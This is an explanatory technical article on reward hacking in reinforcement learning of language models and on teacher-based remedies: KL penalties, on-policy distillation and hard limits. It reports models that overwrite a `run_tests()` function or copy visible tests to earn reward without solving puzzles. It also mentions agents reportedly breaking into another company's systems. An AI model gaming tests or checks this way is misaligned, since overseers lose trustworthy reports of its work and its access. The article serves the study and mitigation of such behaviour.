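# Steering a student policy away from reward hacking with a teacher's gradient: what is preserved and what is lost

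## Reward hacking, teachers and students

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task, a program or a judge scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Reward hacking occurs when the model learns to raise its score without doing the task. One family of remedies adds a teacher, a second source of guidance that shapes how training changes the model (the student). The aim is for the student to learn the task without learning the exploit. The success of such a remedy depends on how much it reduces hacking and how much of the task the student still learns.

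Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) describe a simple example of reward hacking in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on LeetCode programming puzzles. They told the model in each prompt that a function named `run_tests()` would evaluate its answer. Code earned 3.0 points for passing the tests and another 0.5 for compiling. But an answer could define its own `run_tests()`, which would replace the real one. The model could therefore get the full 3.5 points either by solving the puzzle or by writing a `run_tests()` that returned without checking anything. During training, it learned to rewrite the test, though nobody had prompted it to cheat. Some of its versions printed the results instead of comparing them with the right answers, and others checked only the simple examples in the problem statement.

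Failures like this are older than language models. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, recall a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. The consequences can now be more serious. Wong and colleagues mention reward hacking as one suggested explanation for a 2026 incident in which agents running on an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

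### Proxy reward and true reward

The points in the coding example are the *proxy reward*, the reward used in training. The *true reward* measures whether a response did the intended task, which here means whether the code passes the original tests. Researchers withhold it from training and use it for evaluation. A *reward hack* is a response that earns proxy reward without doing the intended task. The *hack rate* is the share of evaluated responses that are reward hacks.

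Wong and colleagues count a response as a hack only if its code passes the test it rewrote but fails the real one. They classify separately responses that solve the puzzle but also overwrite the test, and responses that fail even their own test. The true reward in an experiment is only the best available measure, since code can pass every test in a suite and still fail on inputs that the suite omits.

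The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) classifies test rewriting as "environment-level" exploitation, in which the model alters the medium through which oversight works. Its other levels include padding answers with words that a judge scores highly and exploiting the judge's biases. At every level, very different behaviours can receive the same score.

A natural reaction is to write a better reward. Skalse and colleagues looked at how good a proxy would have to be before optimising it could do no harm, and the answer is discouraging. Call a *policy* any rule that assigns probabilities to actions (a language model is one: given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or piece of a word). Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average proxy reward of policy $\pi$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average true reward. The pair of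 rewards is *hackable* if the available policies include some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

The definition requires that some change in behaviour improves the proxy and makes the true result worse. The coding example meets it. A model that honestly solves one puzzle in five, and whose failures all compile, averages 1.1 points, while a model that always rewrites the test averages 3.5 and solves no puzzles.

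Skalse and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally. A proxy that gives reward only for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that gives reward only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. Their main theorem is that over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random), an unhackable pair of rewards must be trivial, meaning that either one reward is constant or the two rank all policies identically. This is because average reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two such functions point in different directions, some small change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other.

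The theorem does not extend to finite sets of policies, where interesting unhackable pairs exist whenever at least two policies behave differently. Nor does it strictly apply to language models, because a network has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts and so can express only a small subset of all policies. Skalse and colleagues show by example that such subsets sometimes allow unhackable pairs and sometimes do not. They also stress that a hackable reward by no means guarantees hacking. Still, we should not expect that patching a reward will make it safe under unlimited optimisation. They conclude that preventing hacking requires restricting the policies or controlling the optimisation, and a teacher is one way to control the optimisation.

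### Why a rewarded hack grows

Training of this kind typically uses a *policy gradient*. The model writes responses, each response receives an *advantage* (its reward relative to a baseline), and the update makes each response more or less likely in proportion to its advantage:

$$g_R = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ writes response $y$, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the same expression with the sign reversed, as a loss to minimise.

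Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the version that Wong and colleagues used. It takes the baseline from the model's other attempts at the same prompt. With $G$ responses and rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Dividing by the standard deviation matters for rare hacks because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, it enlarges the advantages on prompts where nearly all answers fail or nearly all pass. Suppose the model tries a hard puzzle sixteen times, fails honestly fifteen times with code that compiles, and rewrites the test once. The formula gives the hack an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26. If eight of the sixteen had passed, each pass would have got +1. The number of points for a pass makes no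 difference, since dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. A correct solution in the same group would get the same advantage as the hack.

When all sixteen attempts at a puzzle fail with the same reward, every advantage is zero and the puzzle contributes nothing to the update. *OR Else* (2026) notes that, in practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. So if a puzzle is too hard for the model to solve, the model learns nothing from it until one of the attempts is a hack. The update then makes hacks more likely, so the next batch contains more of them, and each again earns the full reward.

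Whether hacks also outgrow correct answers is a separate matter. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out the condition for a simplified setting: a pass-or-fail checker that never rejects a correct answer, and smooth, noise-free gradient ascent instead of GRPO. Let $q$ be the share of hacks among accepted responses, and let $s_H$, $s_G$ and $s_N$ be the parameter directions that most quickly raise the log-probability of hacks, of correct responses and of rejected ones. The hacked share grows exactly when

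$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The left-hand product is called "leakage". It is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. The other term, "hack bias", is never negative, and it grows as hacks take up more of the accepted responses, which creates a feedback loop. The result describes only one moment of training. The directions shift as the model changes, so growth at one step does not guarantee growth at the next.

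Consider a toy policy with one adjustable number for each behaviour (hack, solve, fail), converted to probabilities by a softmax. The leakage term then equals −1 and the squared distance equals 2, so the hacked share grows only when $q$ exceeds one half. Training therefore favours whichever behaviour already supplies most of the passes, which would be honest solving on easy puzzles and may well be the hack on hard ones.

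Experiments fit this picture. Wong and colleagues found that every unmonitored run hacked on their hard puzzles, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set of the same size, where hacking also came about 70 steps later. In a real model, a hack learned on one puzzle can also spread to the rest, which the toy leaves out, because each puzzle needs its own solution but one rewritten test works on all of them. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) simulates reward hacking with this kind of spread between prompts and the tendency of existing habits to amplify themselves. After being fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the simulator predicted the median step at which hacking would take over in a 4-billion-parameter model, under training recipes not used to fit it, with an average error of about 11%.

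In the same work, which drew on 325 training runs, Deng and colleagues caution against using the starting hack rate to predict later hacking. They define onset as the first step at which at least half the sampled responses are hacks. Some models that hacked more often at the start reached onset later than models that rarely hacked. Sampling more responses per prompt led to earlier onset, as did ordering the prompts from easy to hard. Repeated runs of the same recipe also differed, so a single run is weak evidence of whether a remedy works.

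Reward hacking can start only if the model samples a hack. A run in the main coding experiment of Wong and colleagues has 400 steps of 256 responses, or about 102,000 responses. In a run of that size, a hack with a probability of one in ten thousand would appear about ten times even if training never reinforced it, while a hack with a probability of one in a billion would almost certainly never appear. EleutherAI, a research group, likewise argues that a run is very unlikely to produce a hacker if the expected number of hacks among its completions is many orders of magnitude below one. There is also evidence that hacking does not always grow easily. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports many variations of reinforcement learning in which models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. Part of the difference may be how easy the exploit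 is to find by chance. In the LeetCode case, every prompt contains the name of the function that the hack overwrites.

Once a model hacks on every attempt, the reward does not steer it back to solving the puzzle. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that under GRPO the probability of passing the checker follows a recursion in which 100% is almost always a fixed point, a value the recursion leaves unchanged. A model that always rewrites the test is at this fixed point, just like a model that always solves the puzzle.

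### Scoring the student's own text

Training therefore needs information beyond the reward, and Moya and colleagues prove a version of this claim. Relabelling some accepted responses as hacks instead of correct answers changes nothing in the record of a training run (its prompts, responses, rewards, parameters and gradients), because it doesn't change the reward. So no correction computed from the record alone can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking fewer correct answers. Their remedy is to audit some responses for correctness. A teacher might also supply useful information from another source, such as the behaviour of another model, the labels behind a classifier, or the wording of a stricter prompt.

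To use another model as a teacher, training needs a measure of how far the student's behaviour lies from the teacher's. The standard one is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The order matters. Suppose that at some point in a response the student starts a rewritten test with probability 0.5 and the teacher does so with probability 0.01. The divergence from student to teacher, usually called *reverse KL*, is about 1.6, while the divergence from teacher to student is about 0.6. If the teacher's probability drops to one in ten thousand, reverse KL climbs to 3.9 and the other direction barely moves, to 0.7. Reverse KL is the harsher measure of things that the student does and the teacher would not, and a reward hack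 is (one hopes) a thing of that sort.

*On-policy distillation* trains the student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on text that the student wrote. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes the procedure. The student writes a response, and the teacher computes the probability of each token in it given the tokens before it. Each token's advantage is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, and an ordinary policy-gradient step then updates the student. This step makes a token less likely when the teacher gave it a lower probability than the student did.

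In the older method, the teacher writes the text and the student is trained to imitate it. Thinking Machines gives a standard objection that the student then learns only in situations the teacher gets into, so one early mistake of its own puts it in a situation its training never covered. This objection applies especially to reward hacking. If the teacher never rewrites a test, imitation lowers the probability of that hack only indirectly, by raising the probability of everything else. When the teacher scores the student's own text instead, the correction applies at the point where the student began to hack.

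The teacher's signal is also far more detailed than a reward. GRPO assigns one number to a whole response, which may be several hundred tokens long, while the teacher assigns one to each token. In an example from Thinking Machines, the student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher heavily penalizes the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because that is predictable from the preceding text. A rewritten test would probably show a similar pattern, with most of the protection coming from a few tokens. The penalty would be large where the function's name first appears and small afterwards, because even an honest teacher can predict how a function with an empty body continues.

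Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable", in the sense that a low value always means behaviour that is probable under the teacher. That is true, but it makes preventing reward hacking depend entirely on the teacher. The experiments in the post, on mathematics and a company's internal assistant, show that distillation can transfer skill with little compute. In one, it brought an 8-billion-parameter model from 60% to 70% on a set of competition mathematics problems in about 150 steps. None of the experiments had an exploitable reward, so they don't show whether distillation prevents hacking. The post suggests combining a teacher's per-token scores with a task reward as future research.

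### The teacher's gradient

The *teacher's gradient* is the update the student would receive if matching the teacher were the only goal. For on-policy distillation it is

$$g_T = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \big(\log \pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Big],$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. Set beside the policy gradient, this has the same form. Both average over the student's own responses, and both add up the same directions in parameter space; only the weights differ. The reward gradient weights every token of a response by that response's advantage, and the teacher's gradient weights each token by how much more or less likely the teacher finds it.

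When the student rewrites a test, the reward makes this hack more likely and an honest teacher makes it less likely. The reward and the teacher don't conflict on a correct solution of a kind the teacher would also write. They do conflict on a correct solution that the teacher would not have produced, because the reward reinforces it and the teacher's gradient suppresses it. Nothing in the weights distinguishes this case from a hack, so the student can lose task performance.

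Researchers have let a teacher into training in four ways:

- They add the teacher's gradient to the reward gradient with some weight, so that the student climbs a single combined objective.
- They use the teacher's gradient only as a direction, and keep or remove parts of the reward gradient according to whether they agree with it.
- They reduce the teacher to a *monitor*, a classifier, judge or probe that flags responses as hacks, and its verdict on each sample decides how the student learns from it, or which of its parameters do.
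- They take as teacher the same model under a different prompt, for instance one that forbids tampering with tests.

A monitor provides no next-token probabilities, so it has no gradient as the formula defines it, but its verdicts still change the student's own gradient.

Some of this takes little engineering work to try. Standard GRPO already includes a KL term that keeps the student near a reference model. Thinking Machines says that in code with such a term, on-policy distillation can be a one-line change that swaps the reference model for the teacher.

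### Measuring what the student keeps

Stopping training is an easy way to reach a hack rate of zero, so any claim that a method preserves task performance needs a comparison. Wong and colleagues use three reference points.

Comparing the student with the starting model, before any reinforcement learning, shows whether the student learned anything. A *clean run*, which trains on the same task with the loophole removed, shows how much there was to learn. Suppose the starting model solves 12% of held-out puzzles, the model from the clean run 22% and the steered student 19% (invented figures). Steering then kept seven tenths of the available gain. A paper that reports only the rise from 12% to 19% leaves out the three-point shortfall from the clean run, which steering may have caused.

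The last comparison is with the hacked run, scored by its true reward. Its proxy reward is useless here because a student that rewrites every test gets a perfect score. Wong and colleagues measure the true reward by disabling the loophole at evaluation and counting the puzzles the trained model solves. The gap between that figure and the clean run's score is the damage done by hacking, and so how much a remedy could recover. A steered student can score far above the hacked run and still fall well short of the clean one. It can even have a low hack rate but solve fewer puzzles than the starting model.

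## Adding the teacher's gradient to the reward gradient

The most direct way to use a teacher is to keep the proxy reward and subtract a penalty for departing from the teacher. Training then maximises

$$J(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T),$$

where $R(y)$ is the proxy reward of response $y$ and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of disagreement. With $\beta=0$ this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and with a very large $\beta$ the student becomes a copy of the teacher. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the update splits into a reward part and a teacher part:

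$$g = g_R + \beta\, g_T.$$

Li, Li and Liu (2025) point out in *A Note on Hybrid Online Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for LLMs* that reinforcement learning from human feedback already uses this objective, usually with the student's initial policy in place of the teacher.

Suppose the student rewrites the test in one attempt out of sixteen and fails honestly in the others, while the teacher would rewrite it once in a thousand attempts. GRPO gives the hack an advantage of +3.9. The teacher part adds $\beta$ times $\ln(0.001/0.0625)$, which is about $-4.1\beta$. The two cancel only if $\beta$ is close to 1, and at $\beta=0.1$ the reward's push is nine times stronger. Once half the attempts are hacks, each hack has an advantage of only +1, and the teacher's term has grown to $-6.2\beta$. If every attempt is a hack, the advantages vanish and GRPO alone would give no gradient, but the teacher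 part still pushes the student away from hacking.

### The optimum

Putting both terms under one average shows where training would end if it ran to completion:

$$J(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_T(y)}\Big]=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_T(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

The KL term is smallest when the student equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible student. Its probability for each response is the teacher's probability multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$, with the constant $Z$ making the probabilities add up to one. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this the reward-tilted teacher distribution and proves that it improves on the teacher's reward, though the improvement may consist of hacks if the reward is hackable.

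An invented example with two problems shows how much depends on $\beta$. The teacher solves the first problem 10% of the time and never solves the second. It hacks with probability 0.001 on each. Solving and hacking both earn a reward of 1, and failing earns 0.

| $\beta$ | Student solves the reachable problem | Student hacks the reachable problem | Student hacks the unsolvable problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
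| 0.1 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 95.7% |
| 0.2 | 93.4% | 0.9% | 12.9% |
| 1 | 23.2% | 0.2% | 0.27% |

On the reachable problem, the solution and the hack earn the same reward, so the multiplier raises them equally and the student keeps the teacher's ratio of a hundred solutions to one hack at any $\beta$. On the unsolvable problem, the only alternative to the hack is failure, which earns no reward. With a light penalty, the student therefore hacks nearly every time, although its teacher almost never does.

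The same $\beta$ applies to both problems. At $\beta=1$ hacking has nearly stopped, but the student solves the reachable problem only 23% of the time, when it could have solved it 99% of the time. A $\beta$ of about 0.43 holds hacks on the unsolvable problem to 1%, and the student then solves the reachable one 53% of the time. But if the teacher solves a problem only 1% of the time, the student solves it just 9% of the time at that setting. The lost accuracy is mainly on hard problems, where reinforcement learning had the most to add. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports the same trade-off in a coding experiment, where a stronger KL penalty suppressed hacking but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's.

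Using a teacher that hacks less often helps more than increasing the penalty. At $\beta=0.1$, if the teacher hacks once in a million attempts instead of once in a thousand, the student hacks the unsolvable problem 2.2% of the time and still solves the reachable one more than 99.9% of the time.

GRPO makes this somewhat worse because it divides rewards by their standard deviation, which magnifies the reward part of the gradient but not the teacher part. This has the same effect as shrinking $\beta$. In a group with eight successes out of sixteen, the division halves $\beta$. In a group with one hack and fifteen failures, it cuts $\beta$ to about a quarter. The teacher therefore has the least influence on the hard problems where a hack first appears.

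### What a penalty can guarantee

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) asked when optimising a flawed reward near some base policy must also improve the true reward. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true goal over some familiar range of behaviour. Average speed is a fair proxy for traffic flow when people drive the cars, but not when a trained policy blocks the motorway on-ramps so that the cars already on the motorway go faster. The base policy represents the familiar behaviour, and a teacher can serve as the base policy.

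Their condition is that the two rewards have a positive correlation $r$ over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Write $\Delta J_1$ and $\Delta J_2$ for the student's gain over the base policy in proxy and true reward, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ for the standard deviations of those rewards under the base policy. Then

$$\frac{\Delta J_2}{\sigma_2}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta J_1}{\sigma_1}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

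The $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence is another measure of distance between the student and the base policy. It is the average ratio of the student's probability to the base policy's, taken over samples from the student, minus one. If the proxy gain exceeds the distance term, the true reward must also have increased.

We can check the bound on the reachable problem above, using the teacher as the base policy. The correlation is 0.994 because the teacher rarely hacks. For a student that always hacks, $\chi^2$ is 999 and the bound permits a loss of about ten percentage points of true reward, which matches the actual drop in solve rate from 10% to zero. For the optimal student at $\beta=0.1$, $\chi^2$ is 8.9 and the bound guarantees a solve rate of at least 90%.

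The guarantee holds only if the student never does anything that has zero probability under the base policy. The bound must also be above zero, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that any student will achieve this. The recommended penalty strength is $\sigma_1\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which requires an estimate of how well the proxy tracks a true reward that nobody can write down. The distance must also cover the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes in them. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any penalty on action probabilities alone, no such bound exists in general, because a small change in action probabilities can lead to very different situations over many steps. The two kinds of distance are the same for a language model that writes a single response to a prompt, but they differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

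Laidlaw and colleagues also use a different definition of reward hacking, under which it occurs when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy. A student that solves 99% of the reachable half of a problem set and hacks 96% of the unsolvable half earns far more true reward than its teacher, so by this definition it is not reward hacking. Hacking a problem the teacher would have failed does not reduce true reward, so the theorem protects average performance but does not guarantee a low hack rate.

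Most language-model training uses KL in place of $\chi^2$. The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio, while $\chi^2$ grows with the ratio itself. Always hacking in the example gives a KL of 6.9 and a $\chi^2$ of 999. In a simulator of insulin dosing for diabetes, the proxy prioritized the cost of insulin over the patient's health, and training without a penalty scored −599 (in thousands) on the true reward, against −72.6 for the base policy. A KL penalty on actions raised this only to −73.4. A $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions together raised it to −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. The differences were much smaller with a language model. The base policy scored 16.37, training with KL 16.81, training with $\chi^2$ 16.94, and training with no penalty 9.16. These figures use the coefficient that gave each method its highest true reward.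 A developer without access to the true reward would have to guess the coefficient.

The guarantee depends on keeping the student where the proxy is still accurate. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that this also limits how much the student can learn.

### Dense and sparse parts

The split into $g_R$ and $\beta g_T$ hides a detail. The penalty covers the whole response, so a token matters both for its own probability under the teacher and for the text it leads to. Li and colleagues separate these effects. Let $c_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t})$ be the disagreement at token $t$. With signs arranged for maximisation, the exact gradient is

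$$g=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\Big(\underbrace{-\beta c_t}_{\text{dense}}\;+\;\underbrace{R(y)-\beta\sum_{k>t}c_k}_{\text{sparse}}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Big].$$

The dense part compares student and teacher at the current token. Training code can compute it exactly by summing over the vocabulary, so it adds no sampling noise at a given point in the text. The sparse part contains the reward and all disagreement between student and teacher at later tokens. Training can only estimate this part from sampled responses, and the noise grows with response length. Li and colleagues apply a discount factor to the later disagreement. Setting this factor to zero gives the usual combination of on-policy distillation and reward, where the teacher part is $g_T$ from the previous section.

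Dropping the later terms could matter for reward hacking. For example, the student might first write a harmless comment that the code needs a helper for testing, and then overwrite the test. If the teacher might have written the comment too, the dense part does not penalize it, even though it made the hack more likely, and the reward reinforces it along with all the other tokens. Only the later terms penalize the comment for leading to the hack. Without them, the formula for $\pi^*$ is also no longer exact. Li and colleagues report no experiments, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

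### Joint distillation and reinforcement learning

In *KDRL*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built the combined objective and tested it on mathematics. A rule checked the student's final answers and gave each a reward of 0 or 1. The student had 1.5 billion parameters, and the teacher, a stronger mathematics model, had 7 billion. The student's average score over six benchmarks was 51.4% before training, and the teacher's was 72.5%. GRPO alone raised the student's score to 54.6%, on-policy distillation alone to 56.1%, and the two together to 56.8%. Starting with a heavier teacher weight and lowering it during training gave 57.2%. Most of the gain came from the teacher, and adding the reward raised the score by about one more point.

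When Xu and colleagues added the teacher's log-ratios to the reward before computing advantages, training collapsed within the first steps. Training worked when they used the teacher term as a separate loss. A plausible reason for the difference is that a sum of log-ratios over thousands of tokens can outweigh a reward of at most 1, and that combining them into one advantage per response discards the token-by-token detail.

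They also compared ways of estimating the KL divergence from sampled tokens. One estimator, "k2", is half the squared log-ratio, and its gradient is exactly the dense part above. The more common "k3" gives a biased gradient, and the model trained with it scored 1.4 points lower on a set of competition problems. The difference looks larger for hacks. For example, a token that starts a rewritten test might have probability 0.5 under the student and one in ten thousand under the teacher. The weight pushing it down is 8.5 with k2 but can never exceed 1 with k3. On average, the k3 gradient is that of the KL divergence from teacher to student, which is barely affected by behavior only the student shows. Anyone who swaps a teacher into existing GRPO code, as Thinking Machines suggests, should therefore check which estimator the code differentiates.

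None of the KDRL experiments included a deliberate loophole, and some of KDRL's design choices could backfire if there were one. Xu and colleagues noticed that the teacher's loss can penalise correct answers phrased in the student's own way. They tried switching it off for every response that earned the reward, which gave similar accuracy with shorter responses. But a hack also earns the reward, so this would remove the teacher's correction from the responses that need it. Lowering $\beta$ during training also weakens the teacher's influence just when a rare hack has had time to spread.

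Their default $\beta$ was also only 0.002. By the formula for $\pi^*$, a hack is still worthwhile at that value unless the teacher's probability for the whole response is below about $e^{-500}$. A long response in a style very unlike the teacher's might be that improbable, but one that departs from the teacher only where it overwrites a test probably wouldn't be.

### When the teacher is too different

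A penalty lowers the probability of what the student did, which raises the probability of other answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) gives a small example of how this can go wrong. Three answers have rewards of 1, ½ and 0. The student gives them with probabilities 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50, for an average reward of 0.275. The teacher's probabilities are 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65, for an average of 0.325. Although the teacher's average is higher, a small reverse-KL step towards it lowers the student's. The student gives the half-right answer much more often than the teacher does, so the step takes probability away from that answer. Only about a fifth of that probability goes to the best answer, and the rest goes to the answer with zero reward. Suppressing a hack can likewise make the student fail more often.

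Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence*, found similar trouble at full scale. When they distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model from a larger model in the same family, training was stable. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher from a different family, gradients spiked, task scores fell and response lengths drifted within about 100 steps. They attribute this to the student being scored only on tokens it generated itself. When the teacher assigns low probability to nearly all of those tokens, the penalties are huge and don't indicate what the student should generate instead.

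With a 7-billion-parameter student and the 30-billion-parameter teacher, KDRL averaged 41.7% on mathematics benchmarks, below the 43.4% of GRPO with no teacher. Liu and colleagues instead took the teacher's most likely next token at each point in the student's text and trained the student to make that token more probable. This method averaged 45.6%. It keeps the advantage of training on the student's own text, and the teacher's token also gives the update a direction. It would probably help least once a hack is under way, since the teacher's most likely next token after half a rewritten test may be one that continues the rewrite.

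### The teacher shift as a reward

All these methods still train the student on the hackable reward. An alternative is to take the reward from the teacher as well. The *teacher shift* is the teacher's log-probabilities after its own training minus those before, and it measures what that training taught. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning beyond Teacher* that adding and subtracting the log-probability of any reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ leaves the distillation objective unchanged. On-policy distillation is therefore equivalent to reinforcement learning with the reward $\log\pi_T(y)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ and a KL penalty towards $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, weighted equally. If the reference is the teacher before its own reinforcement learning, this reward is the teacher shift.

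Their generalized on-policy distillation multiplies that reward by a factor $\lambda$. Up to a constant, the best student then satisfies

$$\log\pi^*(y)=\log\pi_T(y)+(\lambda-1)\big(\log\pi_T(y)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big).$$

With $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the student ends up between the reference and the teacher. At $\lambda=1$ it copies the teacher, and above 1 it goes further in the direction that training moved the teacher.

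To test this, Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO to make a teacher, then distilled the teacher back into the original model. On four mathematics benchmarks, the original averaged 15.4%, the teacher 46.0%, the ordinary distilled student 46.5% and the student with $\lambda=1.25$ 48.0%. On three coding benchmarks, the teacher averaged 61.2%, the ordinary student 60.8% and the student with $\lambda=1.25$ 62.1%. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher only to 46.9%, so the student's lead was not just due to extra training. When they distilled a 30-billion-parameter teacher into the 4-billion-parameter model, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 1.25 improved the average from 42.6% to 45.3%. There the reference was the student's starting model, because the teacher's earlier version was not available. In a separate test with smaller models,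 using the teacher's earlier version as the reference gave better results than using the student's starting model.

This method could help with reward hacking because the student no longer trains on the exploitable reward. If someone could train a teacher on a clean version of the task, its shift would reflect what it learned about solving puzzles, without favouring rewriting tests. But $\lambda$ magnifies everything the teacher learned, including bad habits. If the teacher's own training raised its hack rate from 0.1% to 1%, a $\lambda$ of 1.25 would raise the student's to roughly 1.8%.

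The student can also exploit the shift. At $\lambda=1.5$ performance became unstable and fell, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the student favoring tokens with extremely large log-ratios. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) similarly finds the shift reliable only on text relevant to the teacher's training, and *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes teachers that score pathological responses highly.

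### A hard limit

Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, object to the penalty itself. It sums the student's disagreement with the teacher over a whole response, so the student can take one step that is very improbable under the teacher and offset it with a long stretch of predictable text. They prove with a two-token example that no choice of $\beta$ fixes this. An honest response has a reward of 1 and a disagreement of 1 at each token. A hack has a reward slightly above 1 and disagreements of 2 and 0. Total disagreement is 2 for both, so the hack scores higher under any penalty on the total.

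Their replacement limits the average negative log-probability that the teacher assigns to the response's tokens. At every point in the response, the average so far must stay at or below a threshold $d$. A response that breaks the limit gets −20 in place of its task reward, which is 0 or 1. With $d=1$, the hack in the two-token example already breaks the limit at its first token. The best threshold in their experiments was $d=-\ln(1/4)$, about 1.39, which requires the teacher's probabilities for the tokens so far to have a geometric mean of at least 25%. As with an ordinary penalty, the student needs the teacher only during training.

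On a set of primary-school word problems, GRPO answered 76.2% correctly and the limit 76.1%, while penalties ranged from 74.1% at the lightest setting to 65.7% at the heaviest. Reward hacking here mostly meant reaching the right answer by bad reasoning. For example, one problem asked what percentage of a whale's length some attached fish made up. A GRPO student wrongly added the fish's length to the whale's, got 4.76%, and rounded it to the correct 5%. Zimmer and colleagues therefore also had another language model check the reasoning. Counting only correct answers with sound reasoning, the limit scored 65.8%, GRPO 64.4% and the best penalty 64.0%. On a harder mathematics set, the limit scored 30.0%, the best penalty 29.5% and GRPO 27.5%. These advantages are small. Zimmer and colleagues report much larger ones in how often responses stay close to the teacher, but that is nearly the same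 quantity that the method trains.

The limit can also miss a short hack because it applies to a running average, which leaves more room for a single bad token as the preceding text gets longer. After 199 tokens with an average negative log-probability of 0.3 under the teacher, a token to which the teacher gives one chance in ten billion raises the average only to 0.41, far below the limit of 1.39. A rewritten test near the end of a long solution could therefore easily stay under the limit. Zimmer and colleagues considered limiting each token separately but rejected this because teachers' predictions are often uncertain for harmless details such as spacing.

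### A direct test

An appendix to the same work comes closest to directly testing a teacher's loss against a hackable reward. The student was a coding model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. Zimmer and colleagues trained the student on about 4,000 programming problems, with a reward of 1 if the code passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. The prompts contained test assertions, so the student could copy the tests into its answer instead of solving the problem. On 500 new problems, again with the tests visible, they measured the pass rate, which is the proxy reward. They also measured the share of answers that both passed and had no error according to the judge model, which is the closest measure to a true reward.

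| Training | Passed the tests | Passed and judged sound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO, no teacher | 92.0% | 1.8% |
| Penalty, $\beta=0.001$ | 74.4% | 14.4% |
| Penalty, $\beta=0.01$ | 50.4% | 34.0% |
| Hard limit, $d=-\ln(1/4)$ | 45.6% | 34.2% |

Without a teacher, the student copied the tests almost every time. A penalty of 0.001 helped only a little. A penalty of 0.01 cut the pass rate by more than 40 points compared with GRPO and raised the share of sound solutions from 1.8% to 34.0%. In this case, the teacher's gradient both suppressed the hack and left the student solving far more problems than the hacked run did.

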